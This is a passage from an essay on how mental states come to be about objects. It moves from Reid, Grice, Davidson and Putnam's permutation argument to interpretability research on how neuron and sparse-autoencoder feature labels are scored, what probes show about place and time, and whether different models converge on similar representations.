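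In chapter 14, Reid argued that ideas would not explain perception even if they existed. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the argument, philosophers introduced ideas to explain how a mind can be in touch with a distant object such as the sun. But they then have to explain how the mind is in touch with the idea, which is no easier to understand.

In the same chapter, Reid replied to Hume's argument about a table. Hume observed that a table seems to shrink as we walk away from it. The real table does not shrink, so he concluded that only an image of the table was ever present to the mind. Reid distinguished a table's real size from its apparent size, which depends on the angle it takes up in our view. A table two metres wide takes up about 28 degrees at a distance of four metres and about 14 degrees at eight. A table of constant size has to look smaller from further away,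 so the change is what we should expect if we are seeing the real table.

Reid's argument is a good reply to Hume, who had treated whatever changes in step with an experience as the thing experienced. It shows that a close match between a state and something nearby does not make the nearby thing the state's object. It does not prove that we see the table, because a shrinking image would produce the same experience.

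### Sensations as natural signs

Reid distinguishes sensation from perception. A pain is a sensation, and there is no difference between the pain and the feeling of it. Perception has an external object, and consists of a conception of that object and an irresistible belief that it exists now. The belief does not come from reasoning, because infants perceive things before they can reason.

Reid held that sensations serve as signs of external objects. When someone presses a hand against a table, they have a sensation and immediately think of something hard and believe that it is there. They hardly notice the sensation, much as a reader hardly notices the shapes of letters. Reid insisted that the sensation is nothing like the hardness. The table is hard because its parts hold together, which they do whether or not anyone is touching it, but the sensation lasts only while someone feels it.

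The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Reid* quotes Reid's list of three ways the mind gets from a natural sign to what it signifies, which are by our original constitution, by custom and by reasoning. Hardness belongs to the first group because nobody has to learn what the sensation signifies. Seeing that a ball is round depends on custom. The eye receives only a variation in colour and shading, and people learn from experience that this goes with a curved surface. Eventually they notice only the roundness. Reid called this acquired perception, and his other examples include a jeweller seeing that a diamond is genuine and a sailor seeing how heavy a ship is.

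Buras (2018), in *Thomas Reid's Common Sense Philosophy of Mind*, compares the link between the sensation and the conception of hardness to a reflex. Bright light makes the pupils contract, which nobody can do at will. Similarly, the sensation gives people a conception that they could not have reached by thinking about the sensation. Reid called this "a natural kind of magic". He justified it with a general rule that if two things always go together and no known law explains why, we should treat the connection as a basic law of nature or as a consequence of an undiscovered law. This is consistent with what he wrote about day and night, because he thought a law describes what follows what and does not identify an efficient cause.

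An account based on signs might seem open to an objection that Reid himself made to the theory of ideas. In a lecture he compared ideas to the words in a book. Someone who had never heard of writing would not know that the marks were symbols, let alone what they meant. If ideas are symbols, someone has to interpret them, and the theory does not explain who does so or how. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the similarity to John Searle's Chinese Room argument, in which a person follows rules for manipulating Chinese characters without understanding Chinese.

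On Reid's account, nobody has to interpret the sensation, because the conception follows automatically. But the conception must then already be about the table, and Reid does not explain how. He thought that its being about something was a basic fact that nobody could explain in terms of states that are not about anything. He therefore offers no rival to theories like Fodor's, since on his view the kind of explanation they try to give does not exist.

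### Can touch alone give anyone the notion of extension?

Hume held that all our simple ideas are copies of earlier impressions, by which he meant sensations and feelings. If so, the notion of extension, or taking up space, should be a copy too. Touch is the most likely source, since blind people have the notion. In the *Inquiry*, Reid tested this with a thought experiment about a blind man who cannot move and has lost, through illness, every notion he acquired through touch. The man can still reason and have sensations. Reid imagined giving him a series of experiences and asked at what point he could recover the notion of extension.

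1. Someone pricks him with a pin. "He feels pain; but what can he infer from it?" He may suppose that the pain has a cause, but gout could hurt in the same way, and he has no reason to think that the cause has a shape.
2. Someone presses a blunt object against him, harder and harder, until it bruises him. He has a longer and more intense series of sensations.
3. The object touches a larger area of his skin. This would help him to judge its size only if he already had some notion of the size of his own body.
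4. Someone draws the object across his hand or face. He has a new feeling, but without a notion of space he cannot recognise it as the feeling of something moving.
5. He tries to move a limb and fails. He feels only the effort.
6. The limb moves. He feels his joints bend and his muscles swell, and Reid cannot see how this feeling would give him the notion either.

Reid concluded that the notion of extension is neither copied from sensations nor inferred from them. Since people plainly have the notion, he thought Hume's principle must be false.

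Buras explains the result with Reid's distinction between direct and relative conceptions. A direct conception describes a thing as it is in itself, as when we think of hardness as a body's parts holding firmly together. A relative conception describes a thing only by its relation to something else. For example, we think of the smell in a rose as an unknown quality of the flower that causes a familiar sensation. The man in the experiment can form relative conceptions, such as "whatever is causing this pain". As his sensations become more varied, he can describe the cause in more complicated ways, but every description will mention his sensations.

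When the man thinks of "whatever is causing this pain", and a pin is causing it, he is in a sense thinking about the pin, though he has no idea that it is thin, hard or pointed. So Reid's experiment leaves open the possibility that causes supply the referent of a thought, even if they supply very little of its content. But the man's description also fits his punctured skin and his active nerve, so it is not clear that the referent is the pin.

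Reid thought that we often rely on relative conceptions. Lucas Thorpe, in a chapter of Copenhaver and Buras's *Thomas Reid on Mind, Knowledge, and Value*, argues that according to Reid we perceive colours directly although our conception of them is relative. If Thorpe is right, Reid allowed that people can perceive a quality while thinking of it only as the cause of a sensation, which brings his account of colour and smell quite close to a causal theory.

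One weakness of the experiment is that Reid bases his conclusion on his own failure to see how the man could acquire the notion, and someone else might see how. Another is that he considers the sensations more or less one at a time. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré argued in *Science and Hypothesis* (1902) that the notion of space comes from a pattern across many sensations, because we can cancel some changes in what we sense by moving our bodies, but not others. Reid's subject cannot move until the last step, so he has no chance to discover such a pattern.

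Reid could answer that a pattern among sensations would only give the man a more complicated relative conception. The strength of that answer depends on whether someone who had fully mastered the pattern, and could use it to reach for things and find his way around, would still lack something we have when we think of space. Reid was sure that such a person would, and his evidence came from reflecting on his own conceptions.

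### How much depends on dualism, God and agents

Reid was a dualist, who believed that the mind is not material. Buras argues that Reid mostly reasoned from his theory of perception to dualism, rather than assuming dualism from the start. Reid began with how we conceive of bodies and of sensations, found that the two have nothing in common, and concluded that minds and bodies are different things. The touch experiment does not use that conclusion, so a materialist could accept the experiment.

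The step to dualism is much weaker, because people can conceive of one thing in two very different ways. Ancient astronomers thought the morning star and the evening star were two things, but both are Venus. A sensation and a brain state might likewise be one thing. Without dualism, Reid loses his argument that objects cannot make impressions on the mind. He also loses his reason for ridiculing the idea that matter in motion produces thought, although he can still ask how it does so.

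God matters more to Reid's theory than dualism does. In his introduction to the modern edition of Reid's *Inquiry*, Derek Brookes calls the outlook Reid learned as a student "Providential Naturalism". On this view, the laws of nature have no explanation beyond God's purposes, and one purpose of our faculties is to give us true beliefs. God's purposes therefore explain why a particular sensation goes with hardness rather than, say, sweetness, and they set a standard by which a perception can be wrong.

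An atheist can treat the link between sensation and hardness as a plain regularity or explain it by evolution. The standard is harder to replace because, like Stampe's normal conditions, it seems to depend on what the faculty is for.

Reid also appealed to God to argue that sensations are not strictly necessary for perception. Thorpe, in his chapter for Copenhaver and Buras, quotes a passage in which Reid suggests that we might have had the same perceptions with different sensations, or with none. Reid thought that perception without sensation actually happens in one case, because we see an object's apparent shape without any sensation corresponding to that shape. Whether or not God exists, if sensations signify what they do only because of a contingent law, studying a sensation on its own will not tell anyone what it signifies.

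Reid's view that only agents are causes is the easiest part of his position to give up. Without it, he has to admit that brain states cause perceptions, but he can still hold his more important claim, that the causes of perceptions do not explain what they are about.

### The naturalist reply

A naturalist, who wants to explain the mind using natural science, can accept most of Reid's description and leave out the magic. Hard objects regularly cause a certain sensation, which regularly causes a further state. That state makes the hand adjust its grip, leaves a memory, and leads the person to call the object hard. The naturalist proposes that this is all there is to having a conception of hardness. On this view, asking why the further state is about hardness is like accepting all of chemistry and still asking why H₂O is water.

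Reid cannot easily rule out a causal account, because his own rule allows that the link between sensation and conception may follow from a law not yet discovered. His point that sensations do not resemble objects does not count against causal theorists, who never relied on resemblance, and Fodor argued against it. A naturalist also doesn't need efficient causes, because Dretske's theory requires only a lawful dependence between a state and what it carries information about.

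However, a lawful link between sign and object is not enough to determine what the sign stands for, because of the distality problem. William Hamilton, who edited Reid's works in the nineteenth century, saw this difficulty in smell. Reid had called the particles that drift from a rose into the nose the medium of smell. Hamilton replied that we smell only the particles and infer the distant object. Both the rose and the particles are lawfully connected with the sensation, so that connection alone does not settle which of them we smell.

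Reid would have settled the question by asking people what they take themselves to be smelling. A naturalist needs a different answer, and might point out that people who like the smell walk towards the rose, or that someone who feels something hard grips the table and not their own skin. These facts concern what the person does with the further state, so its lawful links to use matter as well as those to its causes. The naturalist must also explain how a perception can be mistaken. Reid did not show that this programme must fail, but it needs more than a regular connection between object and sensation.

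Reid's commentators do not seem to have applied his argument to neural networks, so any comparison is speculative. A complete causal trace of a language model's Paris state would correspond to Reid's chain from object to brain. He could accept every link and still ask why the state is about the city. But Reid could start from his own conception of hardness, whose content was already obvious to him, and nobody has a similar starting point for the Paris state.

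### Grice, Strawson and the right kind of causal link

In the twentieth century some philosophers argued that causation is part of what we mean by "perceive". H. P. Grice defended this view in *The Causal Theory of Perception* (1961), arguing that someone perceives an object only if the object is partly responsible for how things look, sound or feel to them.

Suppose a clock is on a shelf and it looks to someone as if a clock is there, but only because a hypnotist told them earlier that they would see one. The experience is accurate, yet they do not see the clock. In another of Grice's cases, a mirror stands between someone and a pillar, and it reflects a similar pillar that stands elsewhere. Everything looks as it would without the mirror, but they do not see the pillar behind it, because that pillar has no effect on how things look to them.

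These cases support Grice's claim that a causal link is necessary. It cannot be sufficient, because an experience has many causes that the person having it does not perceive. When someone looks at their hand in daylight, the sun and the activity of their retina are both partly responsible for what they see. Counting only causes that affect one part of the scene would exclude the sun, but it would not exclude every unperceived cause. Grice gave the example of objects that are each lit by a separate torch. Switching off one torch changes only one part of the scene, but the person may see the object without seeing the torch.

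Grice therefore specified the causal link by example. To be seen, an object has to be responsible for the experience in the kind of way that a hand is when someone looks at it in good light. He left it to specialists to discover what that way is. What counts as seeing then depends on how broadly we understand "kind of way". If it means light travelling straight from the object to a working eye, nobody could see anything with an artificial eye. If it includes any process that reliably produces accurate experiences, someone might count as seeing a clock when a scientist watches it and stimulates their brain to produce a matching experience.

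The examples also assume an answer to the distality problem. Grice described the standard case as someone seeing a hand, and only that description picks out the hand rather than the retinal image. He was analysing the word "perceive", so he could legitimately rely on cases we already recognise as perceiving. Someone who wanted to use causes to determine what the object is could not rely on such cases.

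P. F. Strawson, in *Causation in Perception* (1974), agreed that perceiving an object involves depending on it, but did not think we need specialists to tell when someone perceives it. People with no knowledge of optics or nerves can tell that the person facing the mirror does not see the pillar behind it. They rely on their ordinary understanding of what it is to perceive from a position, which requires, for example, that the object be within range and not hidden. These conditions exclude the pillar but not the hypnosis case, where the clock is in full view, so we still have to add that the clock itself accounts for the experience in the right way.

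In *Perception and its Objects* (1979), Strawson argued that people asked to describe what they see, without committing themselves to its being real, will still talk about trees, deer and sunlight. They do not start with patches of colour and infer what might have caused them. Reid would have agreed, but Strawson also thought that ordinary people already take the deer's presence to be responsible for their seeing it. On his view, perception can be direct and also depend causally on the object, so showing that it has either feature is no argument against its having the other.

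### Causes, objects and reasons

Ludwig Wittgenstein distinguished the cause of a fear from its object in the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He remarked that fear of a frightening face is directed at the face, but it does not follow that the face caused the fear. Elizabeth Anscombe gave a clearer example in *Intention* (1957). A child saw a piece of red material on the stairs and asked what it was. The nurse presumably said that it was a bit of satin, but the child heard "a bit of Satan" and was terrified. The child was afraid of the material, but the nurse's remark caused the fear.

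The example refutes a simple causal theory of fear, because the event that set off the fear was not the thing feared. More careful causal theories can allow for the example by saying that the child's thought of the material came from seeing it and that the remark only made the thought fearful. They can treat fear of an exam next week similarly. The exam has not happened, so it cannot have caused anything, but the person may have learned what exams are from earlier ones. Even so, the object of a fear may be far from obvious to someone who knows only what brought it on.

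Wilfrid Sellars drew a different distinction in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), between what causes a belief and what justifies it. If a blow to the head makes someone believe that it is Tuesday, the blow explains the belief but gives them no reason to hold it. Sellars argued that when we say someone knows something, we are placing them in what he called the space of reasons, where people can ask for and give justifications, as well as describing an event in them. He concluded that a bare sensation cannot be the foundation of knowledge, because having one does not justify anything.

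In *A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge* (1983), Donald Davidson held that sensations cause beliefs but that only other beliefs can justify them. John McDowell objected in *Mind and World* (1994) that if the world merely causes our beliefs, it never gives us a reason to change them, and it is hard to see how they are about the world at all. He proposed that experience already has conceptual content. Someone who sees that a table is brown takes in a fact, so perception can justify a belief as well as cause it.

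If McDowell is right, a purely causal account leaves out something that a state needs in order to be about the world. But one can accept the distinction between causes and reasons without accepting that conclusion. A thermometer reading has a cause, and nobody would say that the thermometer has a reason for it, yet the reading may still be about the temperature. McDowell would reply that the reading is about the temperature only because people use it that way. The question is then whether a state can be about something without anyone to interpret it, and the distinction between causing and justifying does not answer that question.

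Davidson himself gave causes an important role in determining content. He thought that in the most basic cases an interpreter has to take a belief to be about whatever causes it. To choose among a belief's causes, he appealed to a second person, an idea he called triangulation. When two people respond to a table, and each notices the other responding, their causal chains meet at the table. They have different retinal images, so neither image can be the shared cause.

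Triangulation rules out the retinal images, but the responses of two people in a room share more than one cause. The lamp that lights the table affects both people, and so does the table's visible surface. They also have to recognise that they are responding similarly to the same thing, and it is hard to see how they could do that without already having thoughts about the table. Davidson admitted that he was not explaining thought in terms of anything simpler. Like Reid, he thought that nobody could.

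## Activation patterns: what a state correlates with and how states are arranged

Davidson's interpreter works out what a belief is about by noticing what causes it. Interpretability researchers usually begin the same way, by noting which inputs activate a state and naming the state after those inputs. They also compare states with one another. If a model's states for Paris, Lyon and Marseille had the same layout as the cities, this might help show which state stands for which city.

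### How a feature gets its label

Researchers label a sparse autoencoder feature from the passages on which it is most active, usually by having a language model write a label such as "references to Paris". To score the label, they give it to a language model with new passages and ask the model to predict where the feature will be active.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual ways of scoring a label. In simulation, the language model predicts the activation level of every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual levels. In detection, it picks out the passages that contain an activating token. In fuzzing, it judges whether the label fits the marked tokens in a passage. Detection and fuzzing need much less computation than simulation, so most recent work uses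 them.

*C²R* (2026), a paper on training sparse autoencoders, uses a typical procedure for labelling features and testing the labels. One language model wrote each feature's label from 15 passages, and another, GPT-5-mini, predicted whether the feature would be active on 15 more. GPT-5-mini matched human annotators 97.3 per cent of the time, so a language model can apparently replace a person at this task.

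Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a high score shows only that the label predicts activation on new text, and leaves open whether the feature corresponds to the concept the label names. They use the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot tell apart. The labels "references to Paris" and "the word 'Paris'" are in the same equivalence class unless some test passages use the word for another place, such as Paris, Texas, or refer to the French capital without naming it.

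### One unit, several concepts

A label can also depend on which texts the researchers searched. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an early language model that turns sentences into vectors. They ran it on 624,712 sentences from four datasets: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages used for question answering, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each unit they examined in the last layer, they looked at the ten sentences from a dataset that activated it most.

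On the Quora questions, unit 221 seemed to respond to people asking what a song means. On the question-answering passages, the sentences that activated it most described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they described characters taking something out of a pocket or briefcase. A researcher who looked at only one of these datasets would have confidently given the unit a clear label.

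Pairs of annotators then examined sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the top-activating sets for 25 units, and in only 14 per cent of the sets of random sentences. So the patterns were real, but each unit had an average of 2.5 different ones across the four datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues also tried 33 random directions, and both annotators found a pattern for 82 per cent of them. A clear pattern among a direction's top-activating sentences is therefore weak evidence that the direction is a meaningful unit.

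Their explanation is partly geometric. BERT places similar sentences close together, and each dataset occupies its own region of the space. The sentences furthest along a direction within one dataset resemble each other because they are neighbours, whatever the direction encodes. Similarly, the northernmost villages in one country may resemble each other because they are close together, but have little in common with the northernmost villages in another country apart from being in the north. Annotators also differed a good deal in how readily they saw patterns.

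BERT seems to have some directions consistent across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences into five bands by activation and checked whether the frequency of a word rose or fell steadily from band to band. It did so within a single dataset for 23 to 30 per cent of unit-word pairs, and in all four datasets for 1.9 per cent, which is small but far more than chance would produce. The top ten sentences would be a poor way to find these directions, because a sentence usually involves several concepts.

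*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) suggested that neurons which promote one next token may avoid the problem, especially if researchers draw passages from a varied corpus. But the problem could still arise if such a neuron reached its maximum activation in only one kind of text.

Giving unit 221 the single content "song meanings, or dated events, or taking things out of pockets" raises the disjunction problem again, because some label of that form would fit any set of results.

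### Testing labels on cases chosen to break them

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested some of the best-scoring labels then available. OpenAI researchers had used GPT-4 to label 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. Huang and colleagues sampled 300 neurons from the 0.6 per cent whose labels had a simulation score of at least 0.8. For each neuron, they collected sentences containing words or phrases that fit the label, and others containing strings that activated the neuron.

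On average, a neuron was active on 64 per cent of the strings that fit its label, and only 50 per cent of the strings that activated it fit the label. These are estimates of P(S given C) and P(C given S), the first two quantities in the example of the dogs and foxes. A neuron labelled "days of the week", for instance, was inactive on "Thursday" in one sentence and active in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. Among these 300 neurons, those with higher simulation scores did not match their labels more closely.

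The scores were misleading because of how the researchers had chosen the test passages. Each label faced ten passages, five from among those that activated the neuron most and five at random. Suppose a state is active only on the word "Paris" but has the label "the city of Paris". The top five passages all contain the word, so they cannot expose the mistake. A passage that refers to the city without naming it would expose it, but if only one passage in 10,000 is like that, the chance of finding at least one among the five random passages is

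1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁵ ≈ 0.0005

or about one in 2,000. The wrong label would nearly always get an excellent score. Huang and colleagues made this argument with a neuron that is active on "2000" and has the label "2000 and 2001".

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) included scores from random passages alone, to check that the top-activating passages were not responsible for the high scores. This is a sensible precaution, but passages that would distinguish the label from a rival interpretation are rare in random text too. Someone has to think of the rival interpretation and then write or search for such passages.

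Huang and colleagues also had to decide what the labels meant. They treated "years between 2000 and 2003" as a set of strings, including "2000" and "the year before 2002", since a language model receives only strings. This makes the label testable, but the test cannot distinguish a neuron that stands for years from one that stands for expressions naming years. Other labels were too vague to test precisely. More than 30 per cent contained the phrase "related to", and it is unclear whether "pizza and related food items" covers mozzarella.

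### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

Heap and colleagues tested whether a good score for a feature's label at least shows that the network learned the feature. They used Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters. They replaced the trained parameters with random numbers that had the same mean and spread, trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of both versions, and scored the labels of 100 features from each autoencoder.

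In the larger models, the labels for random networks scored about as well as the labels for trained ones. Scores fell almost to chance only in a control condition that gave a token a new random vector each time it occurred.

In the control network, whose parameters are random, the token "Paris" still starts as the same vector every time, so some direction in a later layer may well be active for "Paris" and little else. The label "the word 'Paris'" would then be accurate. The score measures a real correlation, but that correlation exists before the network has learned anything.

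Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how widely each feature's activations were spread across tokens. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in the random networks they still responded to only one or a few. This is useful evidence about reference, because a feature that is active on many different expressions for Paris probably does not stand for the word "Paris". Heap and colleagues say their result shows that a high average score is not enough to establish that sparse autoencoders find something of interest in trained models, not that the autoencoders find nothing.

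Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. They fixed some of its parts at random values, or kept them close to those values, and trained the rest. The labels scored 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. They also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so that they could check which ones the autoencoders recovered. When the features varied realistically in frequency, three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of them, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71 per cent of the variance in the activations. The fourth recovered 43 per cent.

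A label's score may partly reflect things unrelated to the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests on Neuronpedia, a public website that stores features and their labels. In 91.3 per cent of the passages that activated a feature, the strongest activation was on the middle token. Answering "yes" whenever the middle token was marked, without using the label, gave a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the label.

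That comparison is less certain than it looks, because the website does not store the markings and Chen had to reconstruct them from the software. If the markings on inactive passages were in random positions, the rule's score would drop to 0.880. There was also no sign that the language models had used the shortcut. On passages without it, a commercial model's predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.331 when it was given the right labels and at 0.013 when it was given shuffled ones. So labels contain information about when a feature is active.

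Some researchers now label what a feature does as well as what activates it. The system in *From Input to Output* (2026) scored 91.4 per cent for its descriptions of inputs and 66.7 per cent for its descriptions of effects on the output. The gap may not mean much because the two tests differ, but a label that accurately predicts what activates a feature may predict its effects poorly. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues found that neurons chosen by their labels had about as much influence on relevant answers as neurons chosen at random, except when the labels were about numbers.

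### Features that depend on the random seed

All of this assumes there is a definite feature to label. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model and the same text, changing only the random starting values. They matched the features of the two autoencoders as well as possible and counted a feature as shared if its match pointed in a similar enough direction. The autoencoders shared 42 per cent of their features for Pythia 160M, and only 30 per cent for the much larger Llama 3 8B.

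Some features that appeared in only one autoencoder still had labels that scored highly. One such label, about definite articles and similar words in legal text, scored 0.91. The nearest counterpart in the other autoencoder had a label about punctuation and short connecting words, which scored 0.46. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary of features is a useful way to divide up the activations but should not be treated as a complete list of the features the model uses.

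Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) partly defend the decomposition in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. In their experiments, the features that recurred across runs were mostly responsible for reconstructing activations and preserving the model's predictions. The unstable features mostly responded to rare surface forms and had little individual effect. They also lay within small subspaces that did recur, so the decomposition is less arbitrary than it first appeared. But if the Paris feature were unstable, it would be odd to ask what it refers to, because another run would have divided the same subspace into different features.

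### Probes for place and time

How states are arranged might show more than what activates them one at a time. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave models from the Llama 2 family the names of tens of thousands of places and took the activations at the last token of each name. They then fitted linear probes for latitude and longitude, of the form

latitude ≈ w·h + b

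where h is the activation vector and training the probe sets w and b. They did the same with dates for historical figures, works of art and news headlines.

The probes worked well on names they had not been fitted to. For places around the world, the best probes explained about nine tenths of the variation in position, although they did much worse within New York City. More flexible, nonlinear probes were hardly any better. When Gurnee and Tegmark withheld all the places in a region, accuracy fell but stayed above chance. This test matters because a probe could otherwise succeed partly by learning where each country is and placing every city near its neighbours.

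These results are good evidence that the activations contain geographical information in a simple form. They are weaker evidence that the states are about places. Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan showed in 2009 that one can estimate the positions of American cities from how their names occur in newspapers, because nearby cities tend to appear in similar contexts. The arrangement is therefore already present in the text. A model whose states stood only for words could have much the same internal map if it placed words with similar contexts close together.

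Researchers have since found arrangement of a more grammatical kind. If a model simply added up the vectors for the words in a sentence, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would come out the same. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, showed that an equation which pairs each element with its position can closely approximate the representations in a range of networks, including seven large language models. It is

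E = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

where each f is a vector for an element, or "filler", such as "cats", each r is a vector for a role such as subject, ⊗ combines the two, and W and b transform the result. They could edit the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that the model behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one.

The equation describes how the model keeps track of who did what to whom. It would be equally accurate whether the vector for "cats" referred to cats or to the word "cats", so it doesn't settle what the fillers refer to.

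### Convergence between models

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that when models built in different ways arrange their states similarly, it may be because they all represent the same world. To compare two models, researchers give both the same set of inputs and make a table for each model showing how similar its activations are for every pair of inputs. They then compare the tables. The models can have different units and even take different kinds of input, so a vision model given photographs can be compared with a language model given their captions.

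Huh and colleagues found that larger and more capable models were more alike in which inputs produced similar activations, and suggested that models converge because their data comes from the same reality. The highest scores between vision and language models were only about 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) re-examines the evidence. It argues that larger models can look more alike by chance, and calibrates the scores to correct for this. The effect could arise because unrelated vectors in a space with many dimensions are nearly all close to right angles. If two models have far more dimensions than there are test inputs, each model's similarity table may show every input as similar only to itself. The tables will then match even if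 the models have learned nothing in common.

Whether larger models still look more alike after calibration depends on how similarity is measured. Neighbour overlap measures whether the inputs closest to a given input are the same in both models, while centred kernel alignment compares the models' whole tables of similarities. If two models both grouped cat with dog and wolf, and car with bus and van, but differed in how the groups relate to one another, they would have perfect neighbour overlap but a lower centred kernel alignment score. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that after calibration neighbour overlap still grows with model size, while the growth in centred kernel alignment largely disappears. It also reports that neighbour overlap was the evidence for the original hypothesis. That evidence therefore holds up reasonably well, but it supports a claim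 about local neighbourhoods, not a common representation of everything.

Even perfect alignment would not solve the disjunction problem, since two models could both respond to a fox at dusk exactly as they respond to a dog. Landau and Keren, who make this objection, accept the weaker conclusion that models trained on large datasets develop similar and useful structures.

They also suggest that the results of Gröger and colleagues show practical consequences of the disjunction problem. This seems to conflate two problems. Chance similarity is a statistical problem that calibration or more test inputs can reduce, but the disjunction problem would remain even with unlimited data and no chance similarity.

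Models may also converge because they learn from much the same text. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 language models to list properties of abstract words such as "justice", and sorted the answers into categories such as emotion, social context and word association. The models' answers were more like each other's than like people's. No model's correlation with human answers exceeded 0.37, whereas two groups of people would correlate at above 0.9. When the models were asked to rate words on stated dimensions such as emotion, the best one reached 0.76, against an estimated human limit of 0.89. The study compared answers, not activations, and people may be a poor standard for what justice is really like. But the results show that models can agree with each other for reasons that have little to do with how people understand the same words.

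### Permuting a map

There is a more general argument that structure alone cannot fix reference. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell held that perception gives us knowledge of the structure of the external world but not of what has that structure. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that this would be almost no knowledge at all, and Russell conceded the point. In logic, a relation is a set of pairs, so one can give any large enough collection of things whatever structure one likes by choosing the right pairs. If we know only that the world has a certain structure, we therefore know only something about how many things it contains.

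Hilary Putnam turned a similar idea into an argument about reference in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). He showed how to reinterpret "cat" to refer to cherries and "mat" to refer to trees, and change the other words to compensate, so that every sentence stays true or false as before.

For example, suppose a model has four states, a, b, c and d, which lie in that order along one direction in activation space. On the obvious reading, they stand for Lille, Paris, Lyon and Marseille, and coming earlier in the order stands for being further north. On another reading, b stands for Marseille and d stands for Paris. To compensate, coming earlier stands for a different relation, north\*. One city is north\* of another if the statement that it is north of the other is true after we swap the names "Paris" and "Marseille" wherever they occur in it.

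| Order of the states | Obvious reading | Permuted reading |
|---|---|---|
| a before b | Lille is north of Paris | Lille is north\* of Marseille |
| a before c | Lille is north of Lyon | Lille is north\* of Lyon |
| a before d | Lille is north of Marseille | Lille is north\* of Paris |
| b before c | Paris is north of Lyon | Marseille is north\* of Lyon |
| b before d | Paris is north of Marseille | Marseille is north\* of Paris |
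| c before d | Lyon is north of Marseille | Lyon is north\* of Paris |

Every statement in both columns is true. Four cities can be assigned to four states in 24 ways, and for each assignment, some relation makes all six statements true. Newman's version also works with objects other than cities, such as four coins in someone's pocket.

Adding more facts does not by itself settle what the states refer to. If the model also has states for distances, rivers and mayors, we can reinterpret those too. Errors don't settle it either, since a state that is false on the obvious reading is also false on the permuted one. Nor does alignment between models, because the alignment score depends only on the numbers in the two tables and stays the same if we permute what both models' states stand for.

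### Lewis and natural properties

Most people find north\* a ridiculous relation, and David Lewis thought they were basically right. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) and *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), he argued that some properties and relations are more natural than others, meaning that they mark real similarities between things. Developing a suggestion by G. H. Merrill, he proposed that the correct interpretation is the one that fits best while assigning the most natural referents available. On this view, north is a better referent than north\* because of what the world is like, whether or not anyone has noticed.

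One might reply that someone who grew up with north\* could define "north" as the strange relation with the swap in it. Lewis would agree that which relation is simpler to define depends on the terms a language starts with, but he would deny that this matters, because he took naturalness to be independent of language. This answer will not satisfy people who doubt that there are facts about naturalness.

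Interpreting Gurnee and Tegmark's probes seems to require a similar preference. If they had shuffled the coordinates of all the places, no linear probe could have predicted the coordinates of places left out of the fitting. The activations therefore have a simple relation to the real layout but not to a shuffled one. However, a lookup table could match the activations to any layout, so this difference counts against the shuffled reading only if we should prefer simple relations.

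With this preference in place, extra structure does become useful. If we know only the order of the four cities, we can reverse the assignment and let coming earlier stand for being further south, which is just as natural as being further north. Knowing the distances rules this out, because the reversed assignment would require Lille to be as far from Paris as Marseille is from Lyon. The first distance is about 200 kilometres and the second is about 280.

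Naturalness is much less helpful in choosing between Paris and the word "Paris". The states could stand for cities and their arrangement for geography, or the states could stand for names and their arrangement for similarity of context. Louwerse and Zwaan's result suggests that both readings would fit fairly well, and neither needs a relation as contrived as north\*. A city is hardly one of nature's basic kinds, and a string of letters may be no less natural. So Lewis has a good answer to wild permutations, but with text-only models we also have to choose between two ordinary candidates.

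### "Just more theory"

The other common reply is that the state refers to Paris because Paris, and not Marseille, has the right causal connection to it. Putnam answered that this is "just more theory". If we add the sentence "a state refers to whatever is causally connected to it in the right way", we can reinterpret "causally connected" along with the other terms. On the permuted reading, d is causally connected\* to Paris, and the new sentence is true.

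Michael Devitt, Lewis and others thought this missed the point. The causal theorist claims that the causal connection itself makes reference definite, not people's acceptance of a sentence about causation. Similarly, a string tied from a dot on the map to the town hall in Paris connects the dot to Paris, whatever anyone writes about it in the margin and however people interpret that note.

The same distinction applies to language models. Training a model on essays about how the name "Paris" came to refer to a city would give it more states, and Putnam could permute those as well. A causal theorist would look instead at how the city actually influenced the text and the text influenced the model. This seems to answer the "just more theory" objection. Putnam may still ask why that connection, among all the relations between states and things, should count as reference, but that question arises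 for any theory of what reference consists in.

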